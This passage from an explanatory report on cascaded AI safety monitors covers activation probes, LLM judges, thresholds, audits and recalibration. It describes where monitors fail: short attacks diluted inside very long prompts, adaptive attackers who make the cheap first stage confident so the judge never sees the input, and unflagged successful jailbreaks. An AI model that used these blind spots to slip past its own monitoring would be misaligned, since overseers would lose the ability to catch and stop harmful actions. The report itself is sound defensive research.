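| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that takes the highest token scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe that takes the highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
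| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, was almost as good as Flash on short attacks but missed 88% of long ones, while Flash missed 6%. A judge would help most on these long attacks, but a band chosen on short prompts may well leave them out.

Averaging scores can hide a short attack in a long prompt. Suppose a probe averages one score per token, in log odds, and each token scores −4 in harmless code and +4 in an attack. A 500-token attack on its own averages +4, or a 98% chance of harm. Inside a 900,000-token prompt of otherwise harmless code, the average is −3.996, or about 2%, almost the same as for harmless code alone. Any band wide enough to include the attack would also include nearly every harmless long prompt. An attention probe can do better by giving suspicious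 tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens still dilute their effect.

Taking the highest token score instead of an average creates the opposite problem, too many false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by accident, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of containing one, while a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. The probe in the table that uses the highest score caught every long attack but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. In a screening cascade, the judge would have to read most long prompts. In a two-threshold cascade, the probe might block many of them without consulting the judge.

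As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages the scores within each run of ten tokens, then takes the highest average. A single stray token has less effect on such an average, and even a short attack fills several runs.

Training on long prompts reduced the attention probe's misses to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. The miss rates are consistent with a test set of about 230 long attacks, so the difference between 1.3% and the 3.0% missed by a better design is only about four prompts. The better design therefore seems to give most of the benefit without the extra expense. An automated search through about 2,500 designs found a probe that missed only 4.8% of long attacks, although the search used some long prompts to compare designs.

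Training the attention probe on long prompts didn't fix its other weaknesses. It still missed 29% of attacks spread over several turns and 36% of attacks rewritten as stories. The judge also needs testing on new kinds of input, since Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks.

Length is easy to measure, so a system can send every prompt longer than the probe's training examples to the judge, whatever score the probe gives it. For less obvious kinds of novelty, a developer could borrow from the reward model of Xu and colleagues, which escalates comparisons far from its training data even when its preference is strong. This would work only if the unfamiliar inputs produce activations unlike those from the training data.

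### A probe trained on pieces of conversations

Agents' work raises a related difficulty, because a long session may contain a few harmful steps among many harmless ones. The monitor that Alfano and colleagues published in November 2026, Iris Cyber Probe, gives a new score at every token. It monitors Beam, a model from the company Reflection AI, in three steps:

1. It takes the 5,120 activations that enter one layer of Beam and compresses them into 64 features.
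2. A small recurrent network uses those features to update a memory of 128 numbers.
3. A weighted sum of the memory gives the score for that token.

The probe has only about 350,000 parameters. Its memory has a fixed size, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the session.

The scorer rates each token, but its training labels apply to larger pieces of a conversation. A language model first divides each conversation into separate requests, actions and explanations. It then answers a fixed set of policy questions about each piece, and more specific ones where it is uncertain. A piece gets a label only if all the remaining lines of questioning lead to the same verdict. Alfano and colleagues labelled about a million training pieces this way. This is another way to divide the work, in which a slow judge reasons in advance and a fast scorer learns from its verdicts.

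The test labels came from the same procedure, so the test can't reveal mistakes that the probe learned from the labelling judge. The test may also favor the probe over the language models in the comparison, which weren't trained on that judge's labels.

The probe was much better at locating harmful requests with labels for pieces of a conversation than with labels for whole conversations. In a matched comparison, Alfano and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve up to a 10% false positive rate, rescaled so that chance is 0.5. For harmful requests, it was 0.90 with piece labels and 0.64 with conversation labels. For deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, conversation labels were slightly better (0.96 against 0.95).

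The probe outperforms language models mostly at locating harm within a record. With thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless records, it caught 65% of harmful pieces, while Kimi K3 caught 28%. But at the 5% setting, the two flagged almost the same share of harmful records (94% and 93%). Location matters if the monitor has to stop an action before it happens. The probe's first alarm came during the first harmful piece in 1,586 of 2,828 harmful records, before it in 279 and after it in 795. It never flagged the other 168.

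The monitor had little effect on Beam's speed. With 64 users at once, it reduced output by 0.6% when it ran on an additional graphics processor and by 4.8% when it shared one with Beam.

### One threshold on different traffic

Even a good probe's false positive rate can vary widely between contexts. Alfano and colleagues applied the thresholds from the 5% setting, unchanged, to harmless records from several sources.

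| Source of harmless records | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Real users' coding sessions | 0.6% |
| Synthetic records from automated attacks | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Cybersecurity conversations from Handshake, a data vendor | 9.6% |
| Agent records from Gray Swan, a security company | 19.3% |

The last figure is imprecise because it seems to represent 11 of only 57 records. Even without it, the rates vary by a factor of 17. A threshold that looks right for the mixture could be needlessly strict for ordinary programmers and raise far too many false alarms for security specialists.

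More varied training data helps the probe rank inputs from new sources. Alfano and colleagues trained one version on synthetic records alone and another on a mixture that included deployment and vendor data, each with about 320,000 labelled pieces. The mixture raised the rescaled area from 0.70 to 0.84 on test records from deployment and vendors, and lowered it by only 0.007 on synthetic records. Switching between simulated and real tools within the synthetic data made little difference, so a developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on real traffic rather than more realistic simulations.

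### Attackers who aim at the first stage

Recall on a fixed test set is an average over attacks that the real attacker didn't choose. A real attacker can look for an attack that works and keep using it, so a monitor with 99% recall may still miss some attacks reliably. Even if every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of getting through at least once in 69 attempts, unless the developer closed the account first.

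Cunningham and colleagues pointed out in their 2025 study that an attacker who can make the weak first stage of a cascade certain that a prompt is harmless also avoids the strong second stage. A slightly weaker first stage could therefore help an attacker much more than you would expect from its results on ordinary data.

The main defense is a loose threshold, which Cunningham and colleagues could use in *Constitutional Classifiers++* because the first stage escalates flagged inputs instead of refusing them. An attacker then has to make the scorer confident that the input is harmless, because doubt alone sends it to the judge. Loosening the threshold further makes evasion harder but requires more judge calls.

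Many published tests don't show how well a monitor withstands deliberate evasion, because the attackers couldn't respond to the monitor. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 15,507 attacks on Beam without the probe, and 1,282 succeeded. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, the probe flagged all but 87 by the end of the response, which would cut the success rate from 8.3% to 0.6%. But an attacker with a particular goal needs only one success, so it is more useful to count the goals for which at least one success remained unflagged. There were 16 of these among the 88 harmful goals, and there could be more if the attacker learned from the probe's decisions. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

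Tests of deployed systems are more encouraging. People who attacked Anthropic's production cascade found only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, even though a linear probe decided which exchanges reached the larger classifier. So a first stage that uses little compute doesn't have to be easy to evade, at least when its threshold is loose and the second stage also uses the probe's score. Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode also became less successful after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warns that the remaining 7% miss rate applies to attacks built to find failures and shouldn't be taken as the rate on real traffic.

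Developers would ideally repeat such tests whenever they change a threshold, but doing so with human testers is expensive. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds weaknesses in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. The method is automated, so it could make repeated testing much more practical.

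### Uneven errors across groups

A cascade can improve on average while getting worse for some groups of users or inputs. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that decline to decide uncertain cases. On five image and text datasets, declining these cases could raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gaps between groups, and it lowered accuracy for some groups.

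Suppose a fast scorer checks 100 harmful requests in English and 100 in a language that was rare in its training data.

| Fast scorer's decision | English | Rare language |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 60 | 10 |
| Escalate | 35 | 30 |
| Allow | 5 | 60 |

Suppose also that with a single threshold and no judge, the scorer would miss 20% of the harmful requests in English and 80% of those in the rare language. With the band, it misses 5 of the 65 English requests it still decides (8%) and 60 of the 70 in the rare language (86%). If 95% of harmful requests are in English, the scorer's overall miss rate on the requests it decides falls from 23% to 12%, so a developer who looked only at the average would see a clear improvement. But even a perfect judge would raise recall in the rare language to only 40%, compared with 95% in English.

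Jones and colleagues found a remedy, which was to train models to be about equally accurate on every group before declining any cases. Declining then improved accuracy for each group.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected was also about ten times as likely to flag a harmless security question as an ordinary prompt, so people who defend computer systems would see far more false alarms than other users. This is partly deliberate, since the researchers gave false alarms on security questions much less weight. A cascade could widen the difference, because security questions are likely to get middling scores and be passed to Flash, which is even more likely to flag them.

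To find such differences, a developer has to measure errors separately for each group. Gao's minimum of 299 harmless cases for a 1% false positive rate applies to each group, so ten groups would need at least 2,990. The developer could then set a separate threshold for each group, but if users can choose their group, for example by describing themselves as security researchers, attackers will choose the group with the most lenient threshold.

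### What random audits cost

Harmful inputs that the fast scorer clears don't appear in the system's own records of harm. Anthropic's study of real sessions from May and June 2026 has this limitation. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. The comparison favors auto mode, but it includes only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, so both figures leave out any harm those systems missed.

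The simplest remedy is to send a random sample of cleared inputs to the judge. If the sample includes a share s of the cleared inputs, and d of them are harmful, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − s)ᵈ

In the earlier example of a million actions, the filter clears about 914,000, of which 66 are dangerous. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, the judge would have to audit 4.4% of the cleared actions, or about 40,600. It already checks 86,000 flagged actions, so the audit would increase its work by almost half. The audit would find about three dangerous actions on average. After finding three, the developer could conclude only that the cleared actions probably include between about 14 and 200 dangerous ones.

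This assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. If it catches 89% of the hidden dangerous actions, as it did with the ones the filter flagged, the audit needs about 45,600 checks, or 81,000 if it catches half. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless actions would also produce about 160 false alarms along with the three real finds, and someone would have to read them all.

Large failures take far fewer audits to find. If the filter began to miss 88% of dangerous actions, as the attention probe did with long attacks, it would clear 880 of them. About 3,100 audits would then give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random audits are therefore good for discovering that a filter has stopped working on a common kind of input, but they are unlikely to catch a single catastrophic action.

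### Sampling by score

Auditing can find more dangerous actions if it concentrates on the cleared inputs with the highest scores. Suppose the developer can audit 12,800 cleared inputs, and 40 of the 66 dangerous actions are in the top tenth by score. The table compares three ways to allocate the audits. The last column shows the results if a new kind of attack puts all 66 in the lower nine tenths.

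| Sampling | Chance of a find, 40 in the top tenth | Chance of a find, none in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% of all cleared actions | 61% | 61% |
| 5% of the top tenth, 1% of the rest | 90% | 48% |
| 14% of the top tenth only | over 99% | 0% |

Auditing only the top tenth is the best way to find ordinary mistakes near the threshold, but it can't find confident ones. The mixed sample is a reasonable compromise. It can also estimate the total if the developer counts each dangerous action found in the top tenth as 20 and each one found elsewhere as 100, to correct for the different sampling rates. OpenAI describes a method called LASER that also uses simple classifiers, combined with reasoning models, to find the conversations most worth examining in safety evaluations.

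Another option is to give every conversation a second low-compute check that works differently from the first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. Following a short added instruction, Claude gives the kind of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

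At a 1% false positive rate, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If the 78% and 1% rates held for the 914,000 cleared actions, the check would flag about 51 of the 66 dangerous actions and 9,100 harmless ones, far better than a random audit. It would probably do worse in practice, because actions that one filter misses tend to be harder for other monitors to catch too. The 78% also measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out any harm that both miss. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. A small random sample is still useful alongside it, because the selection doesn't depend on what any monitor flags as suspicious.

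### When to set the thresholds again

A probe reads the activations of one model, so a developer who updates that model has to recheck the probe, and probably retrain it, before choosing new thresholds. The developer also needs new thresholds after changing the judge or the policy, and whenever the system starts receiving a new kind of traffic, such as longer sessions or requests from a new product.

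Some changes show up in the daily count of blocked inputs. If the upper threshold normally blocks 50 of 100,000 inputs a day, chance will rarely push the number above 70. A lasting increase means either that more inputs are harmful or that harmless ones have started to score higher, and reading a few dozen of the blocked inputs should show which. A steady count is less informative, because a wave of long attacks that scored like harmless code would leave it unchanged.

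Audits can reveal those attacks, and developers can use the scores of the missed inputs to choose a response. If most scored just below the band, lowering the lower threshold will send similar inputs to the judge. If they scored as low as ordinary harmless traffic, a band wide enough to include them would send too much harmless traffic to the judge, so the developer needs to retrain or redesign the fast scorer before choosing new thresholds.
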